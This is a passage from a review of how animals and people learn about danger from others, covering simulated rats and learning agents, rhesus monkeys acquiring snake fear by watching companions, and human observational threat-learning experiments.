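Rats have a better chance of learning to avoid a poison that acts quickly. *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat* reports that rats became shy of bait containing calciferols, forms of vitamin D that have measurable effects within a day. Neophobia also protects rats for a time, even from slow poisons. Hadler and Buckle describe farm trials of brodifacoum, an anticoagulant so strong that little more than a gram of bait can kill a rat. Leaving the bait out for one, four or seven days killed 41, 51 and 68 percent of the rats, because some had not eaten enough even after a week.

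### Agents that learn from rewards and deaths

The simulated rats could inherit a general caution about new foods, but not an aversion to any particular food. Björn Lindström, Ida Selbing and Andreas Olsson let agents inherit aversions to particular options in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*. At each time step, 100 agents each choose one of ten options, which could stand for foods, places or actions. Every option carries a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the options are also dangerous, and choosing one of these kills the agent with probability 0.5. In some runs the rewards stay fixed, while in others an option's reward occasionally changes at random.

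An agent keeps an estimate Q of the value of each option. After choosing an option and receiving reward R, it changes its estimate to

Q + 0.3 × (R − Q).

All estimates start at 10. An agent that receives 20 from an option raises its estimate for that option to 13, and if it receives 20 again, to 15.1. It chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q + P), where Q is its estimate for the option and P is its inherited preparedness for it. If every P is zero and the estimates are 13 for one option and 10 for the other nine, the agent picks the option estimated at 13 about 69 percent of the time.

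A lone agent can't learn from this rule that an option is lethal. If it survives a lethal option and receives a high reward, it values the option more and will probably choose it again. Its chance of surviving five such choices is about 3 percent.

Two further genes determine whether and how an agent also learns from others, which gives four strategies:

- Asocial learners use only their own rewards.
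- Observational learners also watch one randomly chosen agent at each step, and update their estimates from its reward as if they had received it themselves.
- Parental learners start life with their parent's estimates.
- Advanced social learners do both.

If the observed agent dies, the observer treats the outcome as a reward of −1,000. A single death lowers an estimate of 10 to −293, and the observer will then practically never choose that option. Its estimate would rise above 10 again only if it saw the option give the maximum reward of 20 ten times in a row. When half of those who choose an option die, the chance of ten survivors in a row is about one in a thousand.

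All populations began as asocial learners. The survivors' offspring filled places as they became free, and agents that had collected more reward were more likely to reproduce.

### What survivors can teach their young

In the runs without preparedness, advanced social learning was the most successful strategy wherever the environment was both dangerous and changing. In dangerous environments that never changed, parental learning also did well, and one of the two usually took over in each run.

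Observational learning alone was generally unsuccessful in dangerous environments that changed slowly or not at all. A newborn with this strategy makes its first choice before it has watched anyone, so it has no information about the options. If seven of the ten options are dangerous, that first choice kills it 35 percent of the time.

Lindström and colleagues point out that agents that learn only from their parents inherit knowledge of good options but none of lethal ones. Agents that died from choosing a lethal option had no more offspring, so they could not pass on what had happened to them. Parents that were lucky enough to survive the same option know only its reward, and their offspring may even inherit a high estimate of it.

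An advanced social learner can see another agent die, lower its estimate of the option that killed it, and pass the low estimate on to its offspring. Once most agents avoid the lethal options, there are few deaths to observe, a problem much like the shortage of sick rats. If one agent in a hundred dies from a dangerous option at each step, an agent that watches one other per step has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing such a death within 50 steps. Inheritance solves this problem because an agent can inherit the low estimate from an ancestor that saw a death, without seeing one itself.

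Survivors are nevertheless good models to copy. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old*, call the reason "demographic filtering". A behaviour that helps animals survive becomes more common among older animals because those without it die sooner. In one of their examples, the right behaviour raises the chance of surviving each time step from 0.85 to 0.93, and half of the young discover it for themselves. Their formula implies that about 64 percent of those still alive ten steps later have the right behaviour, even with a 1 percent chance at each step that the environment changes and makes it useless.

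Adults are more worth copying when the right behaviour improves survival. In that case, an average of 98 percent of the population evolved to be social learners, compared with 38 percent when the right behaviour improved fertility instead. Populations with more social learners took longer to recover when the environment changed, because few of their members were exploring.

### Safety at the price of reward

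Agents born less inclined to choose a lethal option are less likely to die from it, so natural selection can spread this trait, called preparedness, even though no agent has learned that the option is deadly. When Lindström and colleagues allowed preparedness to evolve, selection for social learning weakened, especially in environments that never changed.

Agents mostly evolved inborn preferences for safe options, and these grew stronger almost in proportion to the number of dangerous ones. Inborn dislikes were about equally strong however many options were dangerous. They appeared even when none were, which suggests that random drift played a part.

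Preparedness sharply reduced the risk of death, but it also generally reduced the reward that agents collected. Suppose an agent has an inborn preference of +15 for a safe option whose reward falls from 18 to 3. Even after the agent learns the new reward, it values the option at 18 (3 + 15), so it still favours that option over another safe one with a reward of 17 and no inborn preference.

Preparedness reduced reward most for advanced social learners in changing environments, unless the environments were extremely dangerous. These learners could already avoid lethal options, so preparedness mainly made them less flexible. Asocial learners had no other way to avoid a lethal option before trying it, so they generally gained from preparedness, except in safe environments that changed.

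In all these runs, the dangerous options stayed the same. In another set of runs, only one option was dangerous, and at each step the danger had a 0.001 probability of moving to a different option. Advanced social learning clearly dominated, and preparedness contributed little. The danger still moved slowly compared with the agents' lives. Agents had a 2 percent chance of dying from other causes at each step, so they lived at most 50 steps on average, while the danger stayed in place for about 1,000. A parent's low estimate was therefore usually still correct. With more than one moving danger, the populations collapsed, so the simulation gives no evidence that social learning can protect a population from several lethal dangers that keep changing.

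### Assumptions that favour social learning

Lindström and colleagues describe their version of social learning as a "best case scenario". Observers see exactly what another agent chose and received, and observing takes no time or energy. They recognise every death they see and always treat it as a disaster. Parents pass on all their estimates at once, whereas real offspring learn from their parents gradually and may die in the meantime.

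*The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* describes a different simulation and includes a similar caveat about letting learners copy the payoffs that others expect. Children who saw only their parents' choices, and not the rewards, would probably gain less from social learning. The difference would be large for lethal options, since an observer that sees a choice but not its outcome can't learn which options kill.

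Social learning carried a penalty for the simulated rats, and they sometimes made mistakes, but their starting behavior gave them a different advantage. Rats that behaved at random often died out when toxins were very lethal, so Noble and colleagues started every run with rats that already smelled each other's breath, rarely tried new foods, and knew which of the first ten foods were safe. Their results at high lethality therefore show that social learning persists once a population has it, not that it would evolve in a population that started without it.

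### Later models with death or penalties

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) models agents that learn how much to rely on others. An agent gives a weight to each kind of social information, such as how many others chose an option, and raises the weight when following that information brings more reward than expected. In one experiment with 285 people, participants followed the majority in 92 percent of first choices between two new options if it had usually been right for them before, and in 30 percent if it had usually been wrong.

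The experiment involved no danger, but one of the simulations had eight options, some of which killed the agents that chose them. In more dangerous environments, agents gave more weight to what others chose and less to others' accumulated success. The weights they gave to others' age and immediate payoffs showed no clear trend. Learning may not explain all of the increase in copying, because agents that happened to rely on others' choices may have lived longer and so made up more of the population.

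In Taylor-Davies's mushroom simulations, agents died only after several poisonings, and their survival depended heavily on what they copied. Some agents copied another's decision to eat or discard a mushroom. Others used another's best guess about the mushroom to revise their own beliefs about which kinds are poisonous. When agents could perceive very little in a simple environment, an agent that revised its beliefs this way died sooner than one that ignored others. Copying decisions did not shorten survival when all the other agents learned alone, because a wrong decision affects only one mushroom, rather than many later ones as a wrong belief does.

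*Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) models foraging agents that lose some of their reward when they run into a hazard but survive to share its location with others nearby. With these penalties, the group did best when agents shared information over longer distances than they would have needed without the penalties.

Animals that already fear a predator can also warn others before any of them dies. *Social learning through associative processes* simulates a young animal that repeatedly encounters a predator. An experienced companion is present in half of the encounters and gives a warning call in half of those, so the young animal hears a warning in a quarter of its encounters. It fears the call from birth but not the predator, and has to learn to associate the two.

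## Rhesus monkeys that learn to fear snakes by watching

Rhesus monkeys seem to learn to fear snakes from companions that are already afraid, much as the simulated young animal learned about its predator. The species evolved in India, which has many venomous snakes, including cobras.

In *Fear of snakes in wild- and laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Mineka, Keir and Price (1980) compared ten monkeys that grew up in the wild with ten that grew up in a laboratory. They put food on the far side of a real, toy or model snake and recorded whether each monkey approached it and how disturbed it seemed. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of all three kinds of snake. Most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly, so rhesus monkeys don't simply fear snakes from birth.

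The fear was hard to remove. Eight wild-reared monkeys went through seven sessions of flooding, or long exposure to the feared thing without harm. They reached for food sooner as the sessions went on, but only three showed a substantial, lasting change.

The comparison doesn't show how the wild-reared monkeys had come to fear snakes. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) gives the reasoning that led to the later experiments. Few wild monkeys would have survived a snake attack, so those that feared snakes had probably learned the fear by watching others.

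### Observers and frightened demonstrators

Cook and Mineka (1989) describe the test in detail in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. A monkey sits in a cage facing an open box of clear plastic, with a treat on a ledge at the back. To get the treat, it has to reach over whatever is in the box. It first practises with wooden blocks until it takes the food within 10 seconds on 18 of 20 consecutive trials. Each test trial lasts a minute, and a monkey that never reaches for the food scores 60 seconds. The experimenters also count 12 signs of fear, such as retreating to the back of the cage, clutching the bars or grimacing.

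In 1984 Mineka and three colleagues used this test to find out whether young laboratory-reared monkeys could learn to fear snakes from their wild-reared parents. According to Vaninetti (2023), in the student review *Mineka et al. (1984) Critique*, the young monkeys were not afraid of snakes at the start, although they had grown up in family groups. Living with a parent that feared snakes had evidently not taught them the fear. Six of them then watched wild-reared monkeys react to snakes, in six sessions of 15 trials each. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six became afraid and also showed the fear in new settings. The fear had not weakened after three months without exposure to snakes.

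Six observers are a small sample, but a 1985 experiment had a similar result with demonstrators that were not the observers' parents. Most observers again became intensely afraid. Being related to the demonstrator or having met it before made no difference, but observers acquired more fear from demonstrators that showed more fear.

### How a companion's fear teaches

In ordinary fear conditioning, an animal experiences a harmless signal, such as a tone, together with something unpleasant, like an electric shock, until the signal alone frightens it. In 1993 Mineka and Cook reported three experiments suggesting that a companion's fear takes the place of the shock when an animal learns by watching.

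In the first experiment, the observers' fear while watching was closely correlated with the demonstrators' fear. In the second, some observers could see the snake and others could see only the frightened demonstrator. All were distressed in the first session, but only those that could see the snake were still afraid in later sessions. Seeing another monkey's fear without seeing the snake seems to lose its effect quickly, and by then the observers that could see the snake had probably learned to fear it themselves. The third experiment supported this explanation, because a single session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes. According to Ohman and Mineka, the full effect required eight minutes of watching a demonstrator react to snakes.

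No monkey has to be harmed for this to work, whereas warnings among the simulated rats and agents depended on illness or death, which were often too rare to learn from. A monkey that fears snakes can warn others whenever one appears, even if no snake has ever bitten it. Some observers have later served as demonstrators. One of the two monkeys that Cook and Mineka filmed for their 1989 experiments had grown up in the laboratory and learned its fear by watching. However, every observer also saw films of a wild-born monkey, so the experiments don't show how well a fear learned by watching spreads by itself.

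### Observers that first see a calm companion

If a fear can spread without anyone being harmed, groups could come to fear harmless things. Companions that stay calm may prevent this. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Mineka and Cook in which some monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly with snakes. When they later watched a frightened one, they acquired less fear or none, an effect psychologists call immunization.

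In *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, Askew, Reynolds and colleagues (2015) found a similar effect in children. They showed children pictures of unfamiliar marsupials next to frightened faces. The children learned less fear if they had previously seen others react positively to the animals, or had just seen the animals before. Leaflets with facts about the animals, or an explanation of how people learn needless fears from each other, didn't help.

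Immunization protects an observer from acquiring other animals' fear, whether or not that fear is justified. Many snakes in India are deadly, so the 1986 procedure would put a wild monkey there in more danger. The order in which a young monkey sees calm and fearful companions could therefore matter a good deal in the wild. If its first companion near a cobra is ignorant or reckless, it may later learn less from one that fears the snake.

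First-hand experience may correct a false impression of safety, unless the first bite is fatal. Albert and colleagues had 74 people watch a calm demonstrator, a frightened one or an empty chair. The participants then experienced brief breathlessness themselves on 9 of the 12 occasions when a certain shape appeared. All three groups learned to fear the shape, including the one that had watched the calm demonstrator.

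### Fear of snakes, crocodiles, flowers and rabbits

Cook and Mineka used videotape to test whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened a companion. This is hard to test with live demonstrators, because they are not afraid of harmless things like flowers. Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake on the film with a smaller toy snake, artificial flowers, a toy crocodile or a toy rabbit. Observers therefore saw the same fear apparently directed at different things.

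The table combines the two 1989 experiments with one the same researchers published in 1990. In all the films, the demonstrators also reached calmly over wooden blocks. The 1989 results are averages of each group's behaviour.

| Experiment | Fear on film | Calm on film | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, first group | Toy snakes | Flowers | Most came to fear toy snakes, but not flowers |
| 1990, second group (13 monkeys) | Flowers | Toy snakes | Few showed any fear of flowers; two came to fear toy snakes |
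| 1989, 22 monkeys in two groups | Toy snakes | Blocks only | Fear of toy snakes |
| | Flowers | Blocks only | No fear of flowers |
| 1989, 20 monkeys in two groups | Toy crocodile | Toy rabbit | Fear of the crocodile, but not of the rabbit |
| | Toy rabbit | Toy crocodile | No fear of either |

In the 1989 experiments, each observer watched two films in each of 12 sessions, and each film contained six one-minute scenes of fear. One group therefore saw 144 minutes of monkeys that seemed terrified of flowers, but still reached over flowers as readily as before. Fear of snakes and of the crocodile reached full strength by the first test, after four sessions.

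These monkeys had less evidence than 144 minutes of footage suggests. They saw the same 12 scenes 12 times, and repeats of a scene are not independent evidence. They also paid less attention in the later sessions. If the sight of a frightened monkey loses its effect unless the observer comes to fear something itself, the flower group may have learned nothing from most of the later footage.

In another experiment in the 1990 paper, the same images of flowers and toy snakes signaled whether food was available, and monkeys learned about both at a similar rate. They had difficulty only in connecting flowers with fear, a pattern psychologists call a selective association.

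A bias toward fearing snakes rather than flowers helps an observer work out what has frightened a companion. In a 1987 experiment, demonstrators reacted fearfully while a snake and flowers were both in view, and the observers came to fear the snake but not the flowers. If an unfamiliar snake is dangerous with probability 0.2 and an unfamiliar flower with probability 0.001, and exactly one of them is dangerous, the odds that it is the snake are (0.2 × 0.999) to (0.8 × 0.001), or about 250 to 1. An observer that weighed evidence this way could still learn to fear flowers if it repeatedly saw different companions panic at flowers alone.

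### The dispute over preparedness

Cook and Mineka interpret these results as evidence of inborn preparedness. The main rival explanations do not require an inborn link between snakes and learned fear. Ohman and Mineka reply to several of them, but they are leading advocates of preparedness and hardly neutral.

Past experience could instead explain the difference. People have heard bad things about snakes and have seen many harmless flowers, and repeated harmless encounters with something make it harder to learn to fear it later. This is a serious problem for experiments on people but not for the monkey experiments, because the observers were raised in a laboratory and had never seen snakes, crocodiles, flowers or rabbits, real or toy, before the experiments.

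Attention is harder to rule out. People find a picture of a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes, and animals generally learn more about what they notice. But if snakes simply attracted more attention, the monkeys should also have learned faster when snakes signalled food, and they did not. The flowers were also more brightly coloured than the snakes, at least to human eyes. The attention explanation could still hold if snakes attract extra attention only when a monkey is already frightened. Ohman and Mineka accept something close to this. They think heightened attention could be how evolution made such fears quick to learn, in which case the attention and evolutionary explanations largely agree.

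Another proposal, called selective sensitization, is that any fright temporarily makes a monkey more afraid of snakes, without the monkey learning anything about them. If so, monkeys that saw a demonstrator fear flowers should also have become afraid of the toy snakes in the same films. Only two of the 13 did, and the monkeys that saw a demonstrator fear a rabbit did not come to fear the crocodile. Sensitization is also usually brief, whereas fear acquired from live or filmed demonstrators lasted for three months in other experiments. The final tests in the 1989 experiments came two to five days after training, so they do not show whether those fears lasted longer.

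In 1995 the psychologist Graham Davey pointed out that the frightened monkeys in the films had all been reacting to snakes. Vervet monkeys react differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do too, the observers may have recognised a reaction to a snake and treated it as irrelevant to a flower or a rabbit. Ohman and Mineka answer that nobody has found such a system of signals in rhesus monkeys, and that such a system would strengthen the evolutionary argument anyway. The second reply works only if the signals are inborn, but Davey had suggested that young monkeys might learn them from adults. The crocodile result counts against the idea that the reaction applies only to snakes, but monkeys react to snakes and crocodiles in similar ways. A film of monkeys frightened by something quite unlike a reptile would be a better test.

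Davey also cited a 1993 study in which experience with live insects seemed to make squirrel monkeys more afraid of snakes. Ohman and Mineka replied that fear of snakes is probably more inborn in squirrel monkeys than in rhesus monkeys, and that another researcher had seriously criticised the study's methods.

The monkey experiments provide good evidence that social fear learning is selective, but weaker evidence of how that selectivity evolved. They compared only two kinds of reptile with flowers and a rabbit. Cook and Mineka concede that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys. They also say they don't know which features the observers recognised. The toys were not slimy, fast or unpredictable, qualities that people associate with frightening animals. The researchers suggest testing harmless reptiles such as turtles, and primates that evolved without dangerous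 snakes.

### What selective learning means for new dangers

If monkeys learn quickly only about certain old dangers, they might fail to learn from a companion's fear of a new one, such as a car or a power line. The videotape experiments suggest this possibility but don't test it, because flowers and rabbits are harmless as well as unfamiliar. The experiments may also apply poorly to poisonous plants. Ohman and Mineka argue that taste aversion, not fear, is the relevant defence against poisonous mushrooms.

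Some animals learn about unfamiliar threats by watching. *What can other animals tell us about human social cognition?* gives the example of young crows that saw people in distinctive masks capture their parents. Rats have learned to avoid a candle after seeing another rat get burned. In both cases, however, the new threat appeared with an older sign of danger. The crows saw a large animal seize their parents, and the burned rat was in pain.

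People can learn to fear modern dangers, but the fear may fade sooner than a fear of snakes or spiders. Ohman and Mineka describe a 1981 experiment in which people saw pictures of snakes and spiders, electrical outlets or geometric shapes, some of them followed by electric shocks. All three groups learned which pictures predicted a shock, but after the shocks stopped, the responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer than those to outlets or shapes. Faster fading could be a problem with a danger like a faulty outlet, because most encounters with outlets are harmless and each one would weaken the fear.

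Experiments with guns have given mixed results. In one, people's responses to pictures of snakes lasted longer than their responses to guns, even though the unpleasant event was a loud noise, which suits guns better than snakes. In another, a gun pointed at the viewer and followed by a loud noise was about as effective as a snake followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka suspect that pointed guns were already frightening, since people responded strongly to them before any noise. Even so, years of news reports and films may give a modern object some of the power to frighten that snakes have.

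Wild monkeys may start with a broader fear than the laboratory experiments imply. Meno, Coss and Perry (2012) suggest in *Development of Snake-Directed Antipredator Behavior by Wild White-Faced Capuchin Monkeys* that young capuchins first respond to many species, including some harmless ones, and gradually stop responding to those that prove safe. Other group members influence this process, and their alarm calls may attract young monkeys to places where they can see a predator. A broad initial fear would partly protect a young capuchin from a kind of snake no group member had met, but would protect it less from a danger that looks nothing like the animals it already fears.

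## People who learn threats by watching others receive shocks

Cook and Mineka's monkeys saw another monkey's fear, but never saw a snake hurt it. In most experiments with people, observers see the harm itself, usually a mild electric shock to someone else. Pärnamets, Espinosa and Olsson (2020), in *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans*, ran the procedure with 69 pairs of strangers:

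1. The demonstrator looks at two images, which appear six times each. One image ends with a shock on four of its six appearances, and the other never does. The observer watches both the demonstrator and the images, receives no shocks, and doesn't know beforehand which image is dangerous.
2. A screen then hides the demonstrator, and the observer sees each image seven more times. On-screen instructions say that the image that brought the demonstrator shocks will now bring shocks to the observer too. In fact only its last appearance does, which keeps the threat believable for the next round.

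The researchers measured fear by skin conductance. A frightened person sweats slightly, and sweat lets more electricity pass through the skin. Observers responded more strongly to the image that had accompanied the demonstrator's shocks, although they had not yet received any shocks with it themselves.

These observers didn't have to decide whether the danger applied to them, because they were told it did. But people can also learn to fear something that distresses a demonstrator even when it is safe for them. Observers in a 1976 experiment did so, according to Selbing's *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others* (2017).

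Observers later responded more strongly to the dangerous image if their skin conductance had risen and fallen more closely in step with the demonstrator's. The link disappeared when Pärnamets and colleagues matched observers with demonstrators from other pairs. This correlation doesn't show that sharing a demonstrator's arousal causes the learning.

The evidence on whether empathy strengthens this learning is mixed. *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* reports the strongest learning in people who deliberately tried to empathise with the demonstrator. Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner (2021) report in *Watch and Learn* that a later study repeated the procedure and did not find this effect. They think that knowing how strongly the demonstrator reacted may be enough for people to learn the threat.

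Seeing the harm also helps observers when the demonstrator is anxious. In an experiment with 83 people, Selbing used a loud, unpleasant noise instead of a shock. Some observers watched a demonstrator who looked afraid whenever the dangerous image appeared, before the noise played. Others watched an anxious demonstrator who looked afraid of both images. The two groups distinguished the images equally well, presumably because both saw which image the noise followed. But observers of the anxious demonstrator were slower to stop expecting the noise once it no longer came.

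### Experience, observation and instruction

People can also learn about a danger by hearing about it. *Social modulation of decision-making* describes a 2004 experiment in which Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared people who had received shocks while seeing an image, people who had watched this happen to someone else, and people who had only been told which image to expect shocks with. All three groups showed a skin-conductance response when they could see the image clearly. The researchers also flashed the images very briefly and followed them immediately with another picture, so that participants didn't consciously see them. People who had received the shocks or watched someone else receive them still responded, but those who had only been told about them did not.

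By this measure, watching a shock is more like receiving one than like hearing about one. Studies of brain damage also separate bodily fear from knowledge that people can put into words. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* (Kredlow, Fenster and colleagues, 2021) describes patients with damage to the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. After first-hand conditioning, these patients could say which image predicted a shock, but their skin conductance barely responded to it. Patients with damage to the nearby hippocampus showed the reverse pattern.

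*Social learning in humans and other animals* reports a 2007 finding by Olsson, Nearing and Phelps that the amygdala also becomes active while people learn a fear by watching others. This is only weak evidence that learning by watching and learning first-hand work in the same way. Kredlow and colleagues point out that standard brain scans blur together large parts of the amygdala, and that analyses combining studies of first-hand learning often fail to detect amygdala activity.

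Research on the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that responds to pain, suggests more specifically what the two kinds of learning share. When pain is worse than expected, this region produces a signal that drives learning. *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans* reports a similar signal in people watching someone else's distress. A drug that blocks the body's own opioids made the signal last longer, and people who had taken it still showed stronger learned fear 72 hours later. Another person's pain therefore seems to take the place of one's own, and Mineka and Cook reached a similar conclusion about a companion's fear in monkeys.

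Observers can also learn when to expect harm. In *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning*, Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a man receiving painful heat while a slider moved along a bar. With one bar, the pain came as the slider crossed a coloured stretch, and observers learned to expect it there. With another, the pain came at random, and observers expected it as soon as the slider started to move. In 23 people who watched the videos in a scanner, the amygdala, insula and hippocampus responded more strongly to the man's pain when it was predictable.

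### From fear to choices

Fear protects people only if it changes what they do. Lindström, Golkar and three colleagues tested whether it does in 120 people in *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (2019). Participants learned which of two images was dangerous by receiving shocks, watching a film of someone else receiving them, or hearing instructions. They then chose repeatedly between the images, trying to get as few shocks as possible. The image they had learned to fear carried the higher risk of shock for half of them and the lower risk for the other half.

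In *Social threat learning influences our decisions* (2019), Karolinska Institutet, the Swedish medical university where Lindström and Olsson worked, reports that both kinds of social learning influenced choices as strongly as first-hand shocks did. Participants who had learned the wrong lesson kept avoiding the image they feared, even though they received more shocks as a result.

Experience can apparently weaken the effect of such a mistake. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 people during a similar experiment. At first, people whose observations matched the real risks chose better than the others. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the risks of the two images, and what people had observed then made less difference. Merely seeing the feared image without a shock, which psychologists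 call extinction, may not be enough to correct a mistake. In *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making*, Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues found that the influence on choices persisted after extinction.

All these experiments use shocks in place of lethal danger. Researchers set the shocks to be uncomfortable but not painful, and a participant who chooses badly gets a shock and chooses again. The results show that people use what they learn from watching others get shocked, but not how heavily they would rely on it if a mistake could kill them. If the shocks were lethal, a person who wrongly feared the safer option could die before correcting the mistake.

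People's existing fears can also improve or worsen their choices. In four experiments with 156 people in total, Lindström (2014), in *Socially dependent avoidance learning*, paired pictures of snakes, guns or threatening faces with harmless-looking alternatives. The threatening picture brought a shock 70 percent of the time in one half of each experiment and 30 percent in the other. People generally chose better when the threatening picture was the riskier one than when it was the safer one. Guns influenced choices about as much as snakes did. Ratings from a separate group suggested that people learn such attitudes at least partly from others, including through news media and popular culture.

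Avoiding a danger usually takes extra time or effort, such as a longer walk. In *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* (2024), Mueller, Cohen and colleagues had 89 people watch a video of a demonstrator learning which of two colours was dangerous. A day later, after a reminder, the participants crossed a grid on a computer screen 20 times. Each time they could go through a door in the dangerous colour or take one extra step to use a door in the safe colour.

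Thirteen people always avoided the dangerous colour and six never did. On the first trip, 52 percent used only the safe door, 32 percent used only the dangerous one, and most of the rest tried both. People who felt more discomfort at the dangerous colour avoided it more, but their ratings of fear and physical arousal did not predict their choices. When the whole route was longer, people went through the dangerous door more often, although avoiding it still took only one extra step.

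Participants who chose the safe door also tended to keep close to the walls, as frightened animals often do, and so took more steps than the route required. Every participant had watched the video, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have taken the longer route without it, out of curiosity or habit. The link with discomfort suggests that the video was at least part of the reason.

### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

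Whether a demonstrator's skill matters depends on what the observer can see. In a 2014 experiment that Selbing describes, 42 people chose one picture from each pair, where one picture had a 20 percent risk of a shock and the other an 80 percent risk. Before choosing, they sometimes saw what a demonstrator chose, and sometimes also whether a shock followed. Some had a demonstrator who learned quickly, and others had one who chose at random.

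When observers saw only the choices, they increasingly copied the skilled demonstrator and did better as a result. They didn't copy the one who chose at random, although nobody had told them how good either was. When they could also see the shocks, both demonstrators helped them equally. A shock was four times as likely after the riskier picture as after the other one, whoever chose it, so either demonstrator's shocks could show which picture was riskier.

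Observers can lose this advantage if they believe the demonstrator performs badly. Selbing and Olsson, in *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, told some participants that their demonstrators had performed well and others that theirs had performed badly. The second group made worse choices, regardless of the demonstrators' actual ability. According to Selbing, these participants also made more mistakes in estimating how many shocks the demonstrators had received, and changes in their pupils suggested they had paid less attention.

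Ignoring poor performers could be a serious error where some options are deadly, because unskilled demonstrators reveal those options by making mistakes.

People can also learn whose warnings to trust. In Pärnamets and Olsson's *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (2020), participants tried to avoid shocks while seeing a partner's face. Some partners tended to look towards the harmful option, while others looked at random. Participants learned how reliable each partner was and combined this with their own experience. Agee and Monfils had found no sign that rats do anything similar, at least after a single misleading lesson.

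### What children learn from others' fear

Before they can talk about danger, children learn to avoid things by watching others. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues cite experiments in which 12-month-old infants and toddlers of 15 to 20 months learned fear or avoidance from their mothers' frightened faces. In another study, children aged 8 to 12, adolescents and adults watched a 14-year-old undergo the conditioning procedure. All three groups showed similar skin-conductance responses, but the adolescents tended to extend their fear to other things more than the adults did. One study found that school-age children's bodies responded differently to the dangerous and safe images, although the children couldn't report the difference.

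It isn't clear whether children learn fear better from their parents than from strangers. Two studies of children aged 6 to 12 found no difference, but a third, with participants aged 6 to 17, found that they learned more strongly from their own parents. Adults learn about both threats and safety more readily from people of their own racial group, which could make them slower to learn from a well-informed person of another group.

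### Learning that something is safe

Watching others can also remove a fear. In a 2013 experiment by Armita Golkar, Selbing and colleagues, 49 men received shocks with one picture of an angry face but not with another. One group then watched a video of the two pictures, while the other watched a video that also showed a man calmly looking at the pictures. Neither video showed any shocks. The researchers then gave everyone three shocks without any picture, a standard way of bringing back an old fear. The fear returned in the men who had seen only the pictures, but not in those who had also seen the calm man.

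The man's presence alone did not explain the difference. Another 19 men watched a similar video in which he received shocks and flinched, and their fear returned more strongly than that of the men who had seen him stay calm. Golkar, Haaker and colleagues later repeated the comparison in a brain scanner (*Neural signals of vicarious extinction learning*). According to Selbing, the calm demonstrator again prevented the fear from returning.

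Selbing notes a weakness in the comparison between watching and first-hand experience. Men who saw a video of an unattended screen may have assumed that nobody was facing the pictures, and so learned little about whether the pictures were now safe. The experiment may therefore overstate the advantage of a calm demonstrator over ordinary first-hand exposure.

In the breathlessness study by Albert and colleagues, people who watched the calm demonstrator still learned which shape came with breathlessness before they experienced it themselves. But only those who watched the frightened demonstrator startled more at a sudden noise when the dangerous shape was on the screen than when the safe one was. This difference came from an exploratory analysis, and Albert and colleagues call it preliminary.

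### Fears that nobody tests

The supposedly dangerous door in Mueller and colleagues' study was harmless. Most participants went through it at least once and could discover this. The 13 who always avoided it could not, and each safe trip through the other door would have looked to them like a success.

People give up a false fear when they have a reason to test it. In *From avoidance to approach*, 65 people chose between a safe option and one that paid more but carried a threat of shock. They avoided the better-paying option at first but returned to it once they found that no shocks came.

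Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the danger. Suppose a person thinks that a fear is false with probability f, expects to face the same choice N times, and pays a cost c for each detour. If the feared harm would cost H, trying the option once is worthwhile roughly when

f × N × c > (1 − f) × H.

With f = 0.1, 20 trips and a detour of one step, the test is worthwhile only if the harm is no worse than about two extra steps. With 1,000 trips, the limit rises to about 110 steps. If the harm is death, hardly any number of avoided detours would justify the test, so a false belief that something is deadly can last a lifetime, even in a person who reasons well.

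Fears learned this way can become customs. In *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015), Lindström and Olsson had people choose between two pictures 20 times, after watching a demonstrator who always chose picture A. The researchers warned that a wrong choice would lead to a shock, but no choice did. Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015) reports that participants chose A more than 95 percent of the time. When the researchers promised a chance to win cinema tickets instead of threatening shocks, participants chose A 60 percent of the time.

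The difference fits the strategy "copy when costly", but people may instead copy under threat largely because copying appears to work. According to Lindström's thesis, no reward ever appeared in the version with tickets, so choosing A always seemed to fail, whereas under the threat of shocks it always seemed to succeed. In a further version, the researchers gave shocks at random, and participants chose A less than 70 percent of the time.

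Lindström and Olsson also tested how the choice passed along a chain of people. Ten people watched the original demonstrator, ten more each watched one of them, and so on for five generations. The fifth generation still chose A 95 percent of the time. If people had copied each choice with 95 percent accuracy, A's share would have fallen to about 80 percent by then. Instead, they seem to have followed whichever picture their demonstrator usually chose, which would keep occasional different choices from accumulating.

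A simulation in the same work shows how a rare danger can support a custom that most individuals have no first-hand reason to follow. Each of 100 agents watched another agent make 20 choices between A and B, then made 20 of its own. Over time, agents died and new ones replaced them. Agents tended to copy what they saw and treated each unpunished choice as a small reward.

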